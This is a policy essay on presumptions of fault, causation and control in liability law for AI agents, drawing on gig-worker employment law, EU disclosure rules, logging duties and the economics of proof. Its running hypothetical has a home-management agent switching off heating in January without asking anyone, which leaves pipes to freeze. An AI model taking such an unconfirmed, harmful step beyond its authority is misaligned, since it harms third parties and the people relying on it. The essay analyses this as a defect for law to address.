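| Uber Eats | Switched to couriers employed by subcontractors |
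| Glovo | Kept most of its couriers self-employed and changed its app |

Deliveroo had a small share of the Spanish market and might have left anyway. Glovo stayed and hired some couriers, but it kept most of them self-employed on a redesigned app that no longer made them book shifts and let them adjust the price of a delivery. Glovo argued that these couriers really were independent. Its competitors, which employed their couriers, complained that Glovo was undercutting them, and in 2022 Uber Eats began using self-employed couriers again.

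The labour inspectorate rejected the redesign and imposed penalties on Glovo of about €79 million in September 2022 and €57 million in January 2023, including unpaid social security contributions. Glovo contested them and kept its model. At the end of 2022, parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to six years in prison, to impose unlawful conditions on workers by hiring them without an employment contract.

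Glovo announced on 2 December 2024 that it would employ its couriers, the day before its co-founder Oscar Pierre was due to testify in a criminal investigation in Barcelona. Its owner, Delivery Hero, expected the change to reduce earnings by about €100 million in 2025. The criminal case may not have been decisive, since the bill for penalties and contributions was also growing. But the presumption had been in force for more than three years by then, and Glovo, the largest company to resist it, had not given way to an individual courier in court. It had faced inspectors who could examine the employment status of thousands of couriers at once.

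A person harmed by an AI agent has no such inspectorate. If a developer responded to a presumption of control by redesigning its product so that deployers appeared to make all the decisions, each claimant would have to challenge the redesign separately.

### Six signs of control in Portugal

Portugal added a presumption of employment for platform workers to its Labour Code in May 2023. The law lists six signs of employment, including that the platform sets the worker's pay, supervises the work electronically, restricts the worker's choice of hours or tasks, and can punish workers by deactivating their accounts. The presumption applies if some of the six are present, and the platform can rebut it by proving that the worker is genuinely autonomous.

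Despite the list, Portuguese courts reached opposite results for couriers who did much the same work on the same apps. Some judges emphasised that couriers could log on when they liked, refuse orders and send a substitute. Others emphasised that the company set the price, tracked couriers by satellite and could close their accounts. Judges also disagreed about whether the app was work equipment belonging to the platform, another of the six signs. In May 2025 the Supreme Court of Justice held that a Glovo courier was an employee.

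The same argument could easily arise over an AI agent. A developer's power to close a customer's account looks like control if the question is whether the developer could have stopped the agent, but looks like very little control if the question is who decided to turn off the heating. A list of signs of control does not settle which question matters.

Portugal deals more neatly with subcontractors. If the platform argues that the courier works for an intermediary, the presumption still applies, and the court must decide which of the two companies is the employer. The courier does not have to choose the right defendant in advance. Without a similar rule, the neighbour with the burst pipe might have to.

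### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) requires every member state to give them a rebuttable presumption of employment.

Under Article 5, the presumption of employment applies when there are "facts indicating direction and control", as national law and practice define them, taking account of EU case law. The platform must then prove that the relationship is not employment. The recitals justify this on the ground that platforms have "a complete overview of all factual elements", particularly the algorithms they use to manage the work. The same reasoning would support giving AI companies the burden of proof about their own systems.

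Direction and control are also much of what makes somebody an employee, so a courier who has to prove them fully before the presumption applies must prove most of the case without its help. Chinese fish farmers faced the same problem. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring national rules to make the worker's task easier, and its recitals say that the requirements should not be burdensome, but member states decide the details.

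The Commission's original proposal of December 2021 was more definite. It listed five signs of control and would have presumed employment if any two were present. An app that sets the price of each delivery and tracks the courier's performance electronically would have met that test everywhere in the EU. Under the final text, a court in one country might see the tracking as control, while a court in another might see it as a way of telling customers when their food will arrive. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the platform work directive* (2025) argues that the presumption was meant to be the centrepiece of the directive but lost that status during negotiations and lobbying by the platforms. Portugal's experience suggests that a fixed list would not have ended disputes over employment status, but it would have given workers in every country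 the same starting point.

The presumption also does not have to apply in tax, criminal or social security cases. It covers only work done from 2 December 2026, including work under older contracts. Platforms in Europe therefore had two years' notice to change their contracts and software, whereas California's rule applied even to cases already under way.

Enforcement may matter more than any of this. An authority that thinks a platform may have misclassified someone must act without waiting for that person to sue. Member states must also carry out inspections and train officials to understand management by algorithm. This resembles what eventually worked in Spain.

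The directive also anticipates subcontracting. People who work through an intermediary must have the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly, where appropriate by making both companies liable. In Germany, where food-delivery platforms use subcontractors, the upper house of parliament wants to go further and make the platforms employ couriers themselves. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour. A subcontracted courier may have an employment contract and still find nobody who will take responsibility for it. AI developers could avoid responsibility in a similar way by selling risky agents through small companies with few assets.

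Most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) puts the final number at four, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) points to Lithuania as the fourth. Unions warn that some of the remaining countries plan to weaken their labour laws, although the directive forbids using it as a reason to reduce protection. It is too early to say how the presumption works, even in the four countries that were on time.

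### Why a courier's case is different

A courier deals with the platform every working day, and over a few months can photograph the screen, compare notes with colleagues and learn what happens to people who refuse orders. At least 184 drivers could join Lee's case because Dynamex treated them all in much the same way. But the neighbour with the burst pipe has only one incident to investigate, and may never have heard of the agent before the ceiling came down.

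Employment status also decides many questions at once, including pay, hours, insurance and dismissal. A court's finding that one courier is an employee may settle them for years and for thousands of other people. Unions and inspectors therefore have good reason to pursue such a finding, and companies have good reason to redesign an app or pay for a referendum to avoid one. A finding that a developer controlled one agent on one night in January settles only who pays €40,000. Developers would have less reason to fight any single case, but they could still rewrite a standard contract for very little money.

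The two presumptions also need different rebuttals. A courier company rebuts the presumption of employment by proving that the courier is independent. If a statute applied part A of the ABC test to AI, a developer could avoid liability by showing that its agent was free from control, so developers would face the least liability for the agents they supervised least. California's AB 316 already bars a similar argument. To rebut a presumption of responsibility, a developer should have to show that another party was in control.

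Part B would transfer better. A court could ask whether the agent was doing the kind of work that the defendant sells. A company that sells home-management agents is plainly in the business of running boilers, however much freedom it gives its software, and removing a button from the app would not change that. The developer of a general-purpose model would usually fall outside the test unless it had promoted the model for that use. Portugal's rule on intermediaries could cover cases where two companies each say the business was the other's.

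The largest difference is that employment law governs what a company owes its workers, and the neighbour never worked for anyone involved. AB 5 does not cover ordinary injury claims by outsiders. A pedestrian knocked down by a courier in Los Angeles cannot use the ABC test to make the courier company pay, and must prove under the older tests that the company was the courier's employer. Courts could therefore treat the same courier as an employee in an overtime claim and as a contractor in the pedestrian's lawsuit.

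## What a developer must show in reply, and who keeps the records

The strength of a presumption depends largely on what the defendant must show to rebut it. A German drug company can rebut the presumption that its drug caused an illness by pointing to something else that might have caused it, so the presumption often has no effect. A Californian courier company must prove three separate things to rebut the presumption that a driver is its employee.

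### Four possible replies

Suppose the neighbour has triggered a presumption against the developer over the burst pipe. A statute could let the developer answer in any of four ways:

| What the developer must do | In the burst-pipe case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raise doubt | A plumber reports that the old valve could have failed that week | Almost every accident has another possible cause |
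| Prove reasonable care | The developer tested the model with household devices and told deployers to set a minimum temperature | The court must decide how much testing was enough |
| Prove another cause | The valve would probably have failed in a heated house | The developer loses if the valve has gone to the tip |
| Prove compliance | The developer holds a certificate or met the legal requirements | The requirements may have nothing to do with frozen pipes |

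The developer's reply should match the presumption. Test results can rebut a presumption of fault, and evidence about the valve can rebut a presumption of causation.

The standard of proof determines how much it matters whether the developer must prove another cause or only raise doubt. In England and America, moving the burden of persuasion to the developer changes the result only if the frost and the valve are equally likely causes, or if nobody has useful evidence about either.

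Many European countries have a stricter standard of proof, which we can roughly represent as requiring a court to be 90% sure. A neighbour who has the burden must then show at least a 90% chance that frost was the cause, while a developer who has it must show at least a 90% chance that it was the valve. Whoever has the burden loses whenever the chance of frost is between 10% and 90%. Pennsylvania's rule for gas drillers would therefore be much stronger in such a country, even if it were copied word for word.

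A court with good records should seldom be so unsure, so a legislature that writes a rebuttal rule also has to decide who must keep the evidence.

### The records that would settle the case

| Record | What it could show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The agent turned off the heating at 2.10 a.m. without asking anyone | Deployer |
| Model version and settings | An update the week before had changed how the agent behaved | Developer and deployer |
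| Permissions | The agent could switch the boiler off completely | Deployer |
| Test results | The developer had seen the model take orders to save money too literally | Developer |
| Incident reports | Other houses had frozen, and the developer knew by December | Developer, deployer or regulator |
| Replays | The same model makes the same mistake in a certain share of attempts | Whoever can still run the model |

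The action log matters most. Yao suggests four questions that a court could answer from a good log: whether a person set the agent a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful action, whether the agent had permission for the action, and whether it took a high-risk step without confirmation. In the burst-pipe case, the answer to all four is probably yes.

Given those answers, Yao would treat turning off the heating as an unauthorised way of doing an authorised job, because it serves the goal of lower bills. The burst pipe is therefore not "autonomous drift", although it looks like it from outside. Responsibility would fall mainly on whichever company let the agent take such a step without asking.

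Records of what an agent did are more useful than records of why it did it, because a model's account of its reasoning is unreliable. Even action logs may not be enough when several agents interact. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), the law professor Ellen Goodman points out that it may then be impossible to trace a bad outcome to a single agent.

Replaying the model can fill some gaps, but an expert may need many replays because the model's output varies. Suppose the agent turns off the heating in 2% of winter holidays. An expert who ran 50 replays would see no shutdown about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). It would take about 150 replays without a shutdown to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%. Twenty clean runs are therefore very weak evidence, and the court should require the developer to disclose every run, in case it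 picked the best 20.

The expert needs the original model, settings and instruction, as well as whatever the agent had stored in memory and the weather and price data it received that night. Even a perfect set of replays shows only how often the agent fails. It cannot prove that the agent, rather than the householder, turned off this boiler. A 2% failure rate would still be a serious defect in a product used in a million homes, since it could leave 20,000 of them without heating.

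### Asking for the log in Europe

Article 9 of the European Union's product liability directive gives claimants a right to some of the evidence that companies hold. The neighbour has to sue for compensation first, though member states may keep their own rules on getting documents earlier. After showing that the claim is plausible, the neighbour can request relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal".

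The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. That limit would almost certainly allow disclosure of the deployer's log for one household over two weeks in January, but not of the developer's entire training data. The developer's test results are a harder case because they may cover hundreds of uses unrelated to heating. A court could order the developer to hand over only the tests involving household devices.

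A company cannot refuse to disclose a document just because it contains trade secrets. The court has to consider the confidentiality interests of the company and the interests of third parties, such as other customers who appear in the same log. But it can order disclosure and still protect the secret, perhaps by letting only the neighbour's expert read the test results. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Under such an order, a deployer could not send the neighbour four million lines of unlabelled data.

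If a company fails to disclose the evidence it should, a court presumes under Article 10 that its agent was defective. The company may still offer other evidence that the agent was safe, though a judge may question why it withheld the log.

A defendant company that shows it needs evidence to counter the claim can likewise request it from the claimant. However, the best evidence about the cause is the valve, which belongs to the householder upstairs. If the householder is not a party to the case, neither side can use Article 9 to get it.

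### When there is no log

Article 9 also covers only evidence that the defendant has. A deployer that never logged its agent's actions, or deleted the log after a month, could argue that it did not fail to disclose evidence because it had none. If courts accept that argument, a company that keeps good records and hides them will be worse off than one that keeps none.

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and ordinarily for at least six months.

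These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new product liability rules cover products marketed from 9 December 2026, so for almost a year claimants will have a right to request logs that the AI Act does not yet require anyone to keep.

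Six months is also short compared with the three years an injured person has to sue, which start when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If a hospital's AI triage system wrongly sent a patient home, the patient could sue in time and discover that the hospital had lawfully deleted the log two years earlier. A home-management agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the AI Act may not require its deployer to keep any log for the neighbour to request.

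In June 2026, Yao proposed a broader rule that would require whichever company controls an agent's logging to preserve tamper-evident records of the agent's instructions, actions, approvals and permissions. If the records were missing, selective or self-serving, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design. It could also assume that the missing records would have hurt the company, which is called an adverse inference, or shift the burden of proof. Yao argues for this rule because the company most likely to face liability also controls the main evidence.

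The principle is sound, but the penalty for a missing record should cover only what that record would have shown. If the deployer has no action log, it should have to prove that its agent did not turn off the heating, because the log would have shown whether it did. It should not have to prove that frost did not cause the burst, because no log would have recorded the condition of the valve.

Courts would also have to ask why a log is missing. Wiping it after the neighbour complains is much worse than losing it in a fire. Some deletion is desirable, because anyone who reads a home-management agent's complete log can tell when the family is away. Yao accepts that the proposal needs standard log formats and secure storage, and that nobody has yet tested the wider framework against the outcomes of real cases.

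### Presumptions that favour the company

Some legislators have used presumptions to protect companies. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. In an enforcement action by the state's attorney general, the court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had complied with the law's other requirements.

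Most of these requirements were for documentation. A developer had to describe the system's foreseeable uses, training data, known limitations and testing, and what it had done about discrimination. It also had to report newly discovered discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Deployers could earn a similar presumption, partly by running a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of recognised standards.

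The presumption is about to disappear. The law was due to take effect in June 2026, but the governor signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no presumption of reasonable care, and complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, and a developer's records must include version identifiers and change logs. The law covers decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it would not apply to a burst pipe, but three years is a much more useful period for claimants than six months.

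A bill in Congress would create a presumption in companies' favour. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, or S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It covers agents that people authorise to shop, manage accounts and do similar tasks on very large online platforms. Companies offering such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and their agents would owe duties to users.

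The U.S. Senate's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let the FTC recognise independent bodies to certify these agents. A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complied with its duties. One duty is to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, which is close to the test for negligence. Goodman reads the presumption as applying in any action against the company. The draft expressly requires only the FTC to take a certificate into account, so it is unclear whether a company could rely on one when an outsider sues for negligence. The draft also does not specify how much evidence would rebut the presumption.

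The draft would also require agents to keep real-time records of what they do and give them to the user on request. It exempts records that the user has already told the agent to delete. This protects privacy, but in a case like the burst pipe the user is a possible defendant, who might want the log deleted. Even if the log is kept, the draft gives the neighbour no right to it, and most home-management agents would probably fall outside the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that S. 5051 does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

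Senator Mark Warner's companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, similar to the one in aviation, according to his office's announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Reports of other frozen houses could show that a developer knew about the problem. But companies may report less if they expect claimants to use their reports against them.

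### Whether compliance shows care

Supporters of these presumptions can point out that "reasonable care" is vague, and that a company is more likely to do what is required if it knows exactly what that is. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), expects certification to encourage common standards and speed up vetting. A checklist is also easier for courts to apply. Yao argues that a judge can check whether an agent has confirmation steps and secure logs without knowing much about machine learning.

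A company can meet every formal requirement and still sell a dangerous agent. Colorado's 2024 law required developers to describe their tests, but a developer could comply by accurately describing poor ones. Safety features can also be present but ineffective. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests. A householder who has approved fifty sensible suggestions may approve "apply winter savings" from a beach without reading the details.

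The June draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent company or platform. It would still allow a certifier with five clients that each provide a fifth of its income, even though that certifier would depend entirely on the industry it assessed. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet check agents in the way the draft assumes, but thinks legal requirements could push the technology forward.

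The European directive gives compliance much less weight. A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but there is no presumption that a product is safe because it obeys every rule. Compliance with legal requirements is a defence only if it caused the defect. To use that defence, the deployer in the burst-pipe case would have to show that a law required its agent to turn off the heating.

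A sensible middle course would be to treat compliance as evidence of care if the requirement concerns the danger that occurred. A certificate based on tests of the agent with boilers in freezing weather would help the deployer a great deal, but a data privacy certificate would not help. Even a relevant certificate should satisfy only the burden of production, because a presumption of care would force the neighbour to find the flaw in an assessment that the company and its certifier carried out in private. Colorado may end up near this position. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects businesses to keep using recognised standards to demonstrate reasonable care, even without the presumption.

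Compliance should not rebut a presumption of causation at all, although Germany's exemption for properly run factories allows it to.

### Small developers and other people's logs

Testing, logging and certification cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. A standard of reasonable care can allow for this, and Colorado's 2024 law made a deployer's size and complexity a factor in judging its risk-management programme. Fixed duties are less flexible. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, even an individual who runs an agent only for personal use counts as a provider and would have to register the agent and ensure it keeps real-time records.

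The European directive protects small software companies in a different way. If a deployer builds a small developer's model into its product, the two can agree by contract that the deployer will not recover its losses from the developer. The developer must have been a small enterprise when it put the model on the market, counting any partner and linked companies, so a large company could not use a tiny subsidiary to qualify. The agreement does not bind the neighbour, who can still sue the developer. By contrast, for discrimination claims, Colorado's new law generally voids contracts that would make one company pay for the other's conduct.

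A developer of any size may need a log that only the deployer has, for example to prove that the deployer had removed the minimum temperature on 3 January. If the deployer has deleted the log, the court should hold that against the deployer, not the developer. Each company should answer for the records it controlled or could reasonably have kept. For a developer that hosts the model, these would include the model version and the requests it received from the deployer's agent.

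Contracts can deal with some of this in advance. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover logging and incident notification in their contracts with agent suppliers. A developer that hosts its model could go further and cut off deployers that keep no logs. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, so if the deployer kept no records, the neighbour's expert may have to rely on replays alone.

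## How each presumption changes a developer's incentives

A developer decides how much to spend on safety before it knows whether anyone will be hurt. The damage from one burst pipe is too small to affect that decision, but the same flaw could turn off the heating in 2,500 homes during one cold week, causing $100 million in damage at $40,000 per home. Whether the developer looks for the flaw beforehand depends partly on what it expects to pay if it doesn't.

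### What care is worth to the developer

Let H be the harm and B the cost of taking care. Let p be the chance that the harm happens, and q the chance that a court then makes the developer pay for it. Both chances depend on care, so p0 and q0 apply without it, and p1 and q1 with it. A developer that thinks only about money will take care if

H × (p0·q0 − p1·q1) > B

Suppose H is $100m, and that care costs $4m and reduces the chance of harm from 10% to 4%. Care then prevents $6m of expected harm, so society is better off if the developer takes it. Whether the developer agrees depends on the liability rule. The figures for q here are invented, like the rest:

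| Rule | Chance of paying without care (q0) | Chance of paying with care (q1) | What care saves the developer | Worth $4m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 30% | 5% | $2.8m | No |
| Presumption of fault, rebutted by good evidence of care | 80% | 20% | $7.2m | Yes |
| Presumption of fault, rebutted by paperwork | 35% | 20% | $2.7m | No |
| Strict liability | 100% | 100% | $6m | Yes |

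Under ordinary negligence, a careless developer expects to pay $3m (10% × 30% × $100m) and a careful one $0.2m. Taking care therefore saves the developer $2.8m, which is less than the care costs.

A presumption of fault gives developers a reason to spend more on precautions than the harm those precautions prevent, because precautions reduce both the chance of an accident and the chance of losing the case afterwards. A developer might, for example, spend $7m to prevent $6m of harm. Strict liability avoids this waste because precautions reduce only the chance of an accident, not the developer's liability if one happens.

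If paperwork is enough to rebut the presumption, a careless developer can buy the paperwork too. Both developers then expect to pay more than under ordinary negligence, but taking care reduces a developer's expected payments by slightly less than it did before. The presumption here raises the careful developer's chance of paying by 15 percentage points and the careless developer's by 5. With these accident rates, a presumption weakens the incentive to take care if the careful developer's increase is more than two and a half times the careless developer's.

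The rise from 30% to 80% would come mainly from cases in which the claimant cannot prove much and the developer has no good answer. The Spanish law professor Gómez (2001) points out in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability* that a court will almost never find the evidence exactly balanced, so the rise would not come from ties.

The table also leaves out reputation. Ramakrishnan cites research that found the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose. A finding of carelessness probably hurts a company's reputation more than a finding of strict liability, which doesn't depend on how the company behaved. Developers may therefore gain more from taking care under the negligence rules than the table suggests.

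### When the burden of proof changes nothing

According to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997), the burden of proof has no effect on care when both sides know what the evidence shows, the evidence is conclusive, and presenting it costs little compared with the amount at stake. The defendant then loses if it was careless and wins otherwise, whoever has the burden. In the example above, care would save the developer $10m. If the developer had the burden and proving its care cost $5m, it would spend that money in the 4% of cases where an accident happened despite its care, adding only $0.2m to the expected cost of care.

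The burst-pipe case does not meet these conditions, because only the developer knows its test results. Hay and Spier make no claim about how much the burden of proof affects behaviour in practice.

Gómez changes one assumption in their model, so that a careless defendant pays only for the harm that care would have prevented. Care now saves the developer in the example $6m on average, before the cost of proof, and the developer would still take care unless proving it cost more than $50m. But a more dangerous agent might cause the same $100m of harm 36% of the time without care and 30% with it. Care would still prevent $6m of harm for $4m, but the careful developer would have to defend itself after 30% of its releases. If each defence cost $7m, care would no longer be worthwhile.

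Gómez concludes that requiring defendants to prove they were careful suits activities that are fairly safe when done carefully, while strict liability suits activities that remain dangerous even then. Spain's Supreme Court had treated the two rules as nearly the same. A home-management agent probably belongs in the first group, since setting a minimum temperature would prevent most frozen pipes. An agent that can attack computer networks may belong in the second.

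Hay and Spier focus more on the cost of litigation. In their model, who should bear the burden of proof depends on how likely each side is to be right and what it would cost that side to prove it. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and accident rates are 10% for careless developers and 4% for careful ones. A developer that has had an accident is still 3.6 times as likely to be careful as careless. The burden should then move to the developer only if proof would cost the claimant more than 3.6 times what it would cost the developer.

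Proof might well cost the claimant that much more. Hay and Spier note that a claimant may have to search through piles of documents when the defendant already knows which ones matter. A narrower trigger would also strengthen the case for moving the burden to the developer. In the earlier example where about 85% of the companies with incidents were careless, the developer should have the burden even if proof costs the developer five times what it would cost the claimant.

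Other economists reach less encouraging results. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico 2008) finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party has the greatest effect on that conduct. On this view, claimants should have to prove that developers were careless. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that the ordinary standard of proof can produce the right amount of care even if the parties distort the evidence. When it produces bad results instead, telling courts who has the burden helps. Economic theory therefore gives no general reason to expect that a presumption will make developers more careful. The best argument for one is specific to AI and depends on developers having evidence that claimants cannot get.

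### Lawsuits and settlements

A presumption also affects how many people sue. In *A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000), a strong presumption in the defendant's favour prevents lawsuits but encourages carelessness. A strong presumption for claimants does the reverse, and a moderate one produces some of both. The best strength depends on how much society needs the defendant's effort, what it costs to sue, and how much more easily a diligent defendant can defend itself than a careless one.

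Paperwork makes a poor rebuttal of the presumption because a careless developer can produce it as easily as a careful one. A record showing that the developer found a problem and fixed it is harder for a careless developer to produce than for a careful one.

Most disputes settle, and even careful developers may pay something in those settlements. Hay and Spier note that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay to avoid the cost of proving it did nothing wrong, which can attract weak claims. If defending each claim costs $25,000, a developer that is certain to win might still offer almost that much to settle. A large developer can refuse more easily because it can reuse the same test records in hundreds of cases, which reduces the cost of each defence, but a small developer facing a single claim has to assemble all its evidence for that case.

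When the developer was careless, however, a presumption can make settlement cheaper. Both sides know the neighbour would not have to spend money proving it, so they have less to negotiate.

### Losses that would have happened anyway

The model so far assumes that everyone knows the agent caused the harm. Now suppose that pipes burst in 1,000 homes running the same agent, each causing €40,000 of damage. The agent caused 300 of the bursts, and 700 pipes had valves that would have failed anyway, but nobody can tell which were which. The developer could have made a change for €6m that would have prevented 200 of the 300. If causation is the only issue in dispute, the developer would pay:

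| Rule | Without the change | With the change | What the change saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Presumption of causation that the developer cannot rebut | €40m | €32m | €8m |
| Proportional liability, using the true share | €12m | €4m | €8m |
| Proportional liability, always using 30% | €12m | €9.6m | €2.4m |

Under the ordinary standard, the developer may pay nothing, because the agent probably did not cause the burst in any particular home. Under the presumption, the developer pays for all 1,000 homes. Under proportional liability, it pays 30% of each loss, or €12,000 per home, for a total of €12m, which equals the damage the agent caused.

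The presumption and accurate proportional liability give the developer the same reason to make the change, since it would save €8m under either rule. Under the presumption, however, the developer also pays an extra €28m for bad valves. This would not affect the decision about the change but might lead the developer not to sell the agent at all.

Proportional liability needs good data about each model. If courts applied an industry-wide figure of 30%, a developer would save only €2.4m by making its own agent safer, so it would not spend the €6m required. For most agents, nobody yet has data good enough to replace an industry-wide figure. Under the ordinary standard, a developer whose agents cause 60% of the losses may have to pay for all of them, including the 40% it did not cause.

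American courts sometimes avoid awarding nothing by relaxing the proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan describes a 1962 case in which a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court awarded full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a court could find that the negligence caused it.

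Turning off the heating in January is careless mainly because it makes pipes freeze, so this reasoning would help the neighbour. It also gives developers a better incentive than a presumption that applies to everyone, because it makes only careless developers more likely to pay. But the neighbour would first have to prove carelessness or rely on a presumption of fault.

### Control, research and logs

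Several companies can make an agent safer, and a presumption of control can weaken one company's incentives while strengthening another's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard point from the economics of accident law, that a company will spend too little on safety if a rule leaves it with nothing to lose. If the developer always paid for frozen pipes, the deployer would have little reason to set a minimum temperature. But a developer that could avoid liability by pointing to any unwise setting would have little reason to make the model cautious.

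In *Liability for robots II*, the economists Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule that would give a robot's operator, its manufacturer and the victim each a stake in preventing accidents. The operator and the victim would each bear losses caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents in which neither was negligent, even if the robot had no defect.

This rule is meant to encourage safety research in particular. A court can check whether a company set a minimum temperature, but it can hardly tell how much the company should have spent inventing a safer model. In the mathematical model that Guerra and colleagues use, doubling the research halves the expected harm. If $10m of research leaves $10m of expected harm, the developer's choices look like this:

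| Research | Expected harm | Developer's total cost if it pays for all the harm | Total cost if it pays for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $20m | $25m | $10m |
| $10m | $10m | $20m | $12.5m |
| $20m | $5m | $25m | $21.25m |

A developer that pays for all the harm spends $10m on precautions, which is the best amount for society. One that pays for a quarter of the harm spends only $5m, and the expected harm doubles. A presumption of fault does little to fix this, because the developer can rebut it by showing that it took the precautions a court knows to ask about.

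Residual liability also gives manufacturers a reason to keep evidence. They escape liability only by proving that somebody else was negligent, so Guerra and colleagues expect them to install things like black boxes in cars and decision logs in surgical robots. A presumption of developer control would have a similar effect. A developer that could clear itself by proving that the deployer had removed the minimum temperature would want the agent to record every change to its permissions. *Presumption of Negligence* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2024) treats this investment in evidence as a main effect of presumptions, alongside their effects on care and the amount of risky activity, and calls this the "best discovery-bearer" approach.

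Guerra, Parisi and Pi also argue that costs pass more easily from manufacturer to customer than from customer to manufacturer. A manufacturer can measure how much a customer uses a robot and charge a fee to match the risk, but a customer cannot easily judge the robot's safety and pay the manufacturer to improve it. This is a reason to presume that the developer had control. But even if the presumption falls first on the deployer, some of the cost will still reach the developer whenever the deployer can pass the claim on.

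The model treats everyone involved in making the robot as a single manufacturer, so it does not settle which company should be held liable first. It also assumes a competitive market and a human operator with some control. For a robot that needs no operator, the proposal becomes strict liability with a defence for the victim's own negligence. Guerra, Parisi and Pi acknowledge that nobody can yet observe the rule in practice.

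A badly drafted presumption of control could also encourage developers to release their models in a riskier way. Ramakrishnan observes that a developer that hosts its model can log what people do with it, while the victim of an attack that used an open-weight model may struggle to show which model the attacker used. Because victims must prove causation, developers already have a reason to release open weights, which is the riskier choice. A statute that presumed control only over hosted models would give them another reason. Presuming control over every model, in the form its developer released it, would at least avoid adding to this incentive.

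### Whether to release at all

In the first example, $4m of expected harm remains even when the developer takes care. The developer expects to pay $0.2m of that under ordinary negligence, $0.8m under the presumption of fault and all $4m under strict liability. If the model would earn $3m after the cost of care, the developer would release it under either negligence rule but not under strict liability.

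If nobody else benefits, strict liability gives the better result, because the model does more harm than good. But if other people gain $5m in benefits the developer cannot charge for, releasing the model makes society $4m better off, and strict liability would prevent the release. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it ignores such benefits. A model that finds software flaws, for example, might help defenders more than attackers even if the developer earns little from the defenders.

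Requiring less evidence to hold people liable deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless or useful ones, because people fear being wrongly held liable. Kaplow (2012) studies this trade-off in law generally in *Burden of Proof*. He argues that courts should require less evidence where the harm is extreme and easy to deter and there is little useful activity to discourage, and strong evidence in the opposite case.

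This makes a single presumption for all AI agents hard to defend. A presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion might suit agents that can break into computer networks, at least if developers can prevent most break-ins at a reasonable cost. The same presumption would be excessive for agents that book fitness classes.

Kaplow also shows that requiring stronger evidence can fail to protect the innocent, because it can weaken deterrence. More harm then leads to more investigations, in which some innocent people will be blamed. A careful developer could therefore benefit from a rule that makes its careless competitors behave better, even if the rule slightly raises its own chance of losing a case.

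### Insurance and insolvency

An insured developer worries mainly about its premium. Under the presumption of fault, the insurer expects to pay $8m for a careless developer and $0.8m for a careful one. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and charges both the same, taking care does not lower a developer's premium. An insurer that can tell them apart could offer the careful developer a discount of up to $7.2m, so insurers would have good reason to ask for the same tests and logs that would rebut the presumption in court.

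Insurance also makes wider liability more expensive. In a paper whose abstract Robinette reproduces, Mark Geistfeld argues that many injured people already have their own insurance, so making companies insure against the same losses means paying for cover twice. Customers bear the extra cost through higher prices, and may lose overall if the agents do not become much safer. The neighbour's home insurance might already cover the ceiling, for example. If the home insurer can recover the money from the developer's insurer, home insurance should become cheaper and the duplication smaller, but both insurers still have to handle the claim. Geistfeld's argument is about strict liability, and it applies less strongly to a presumption that careful developers can usually rebut.

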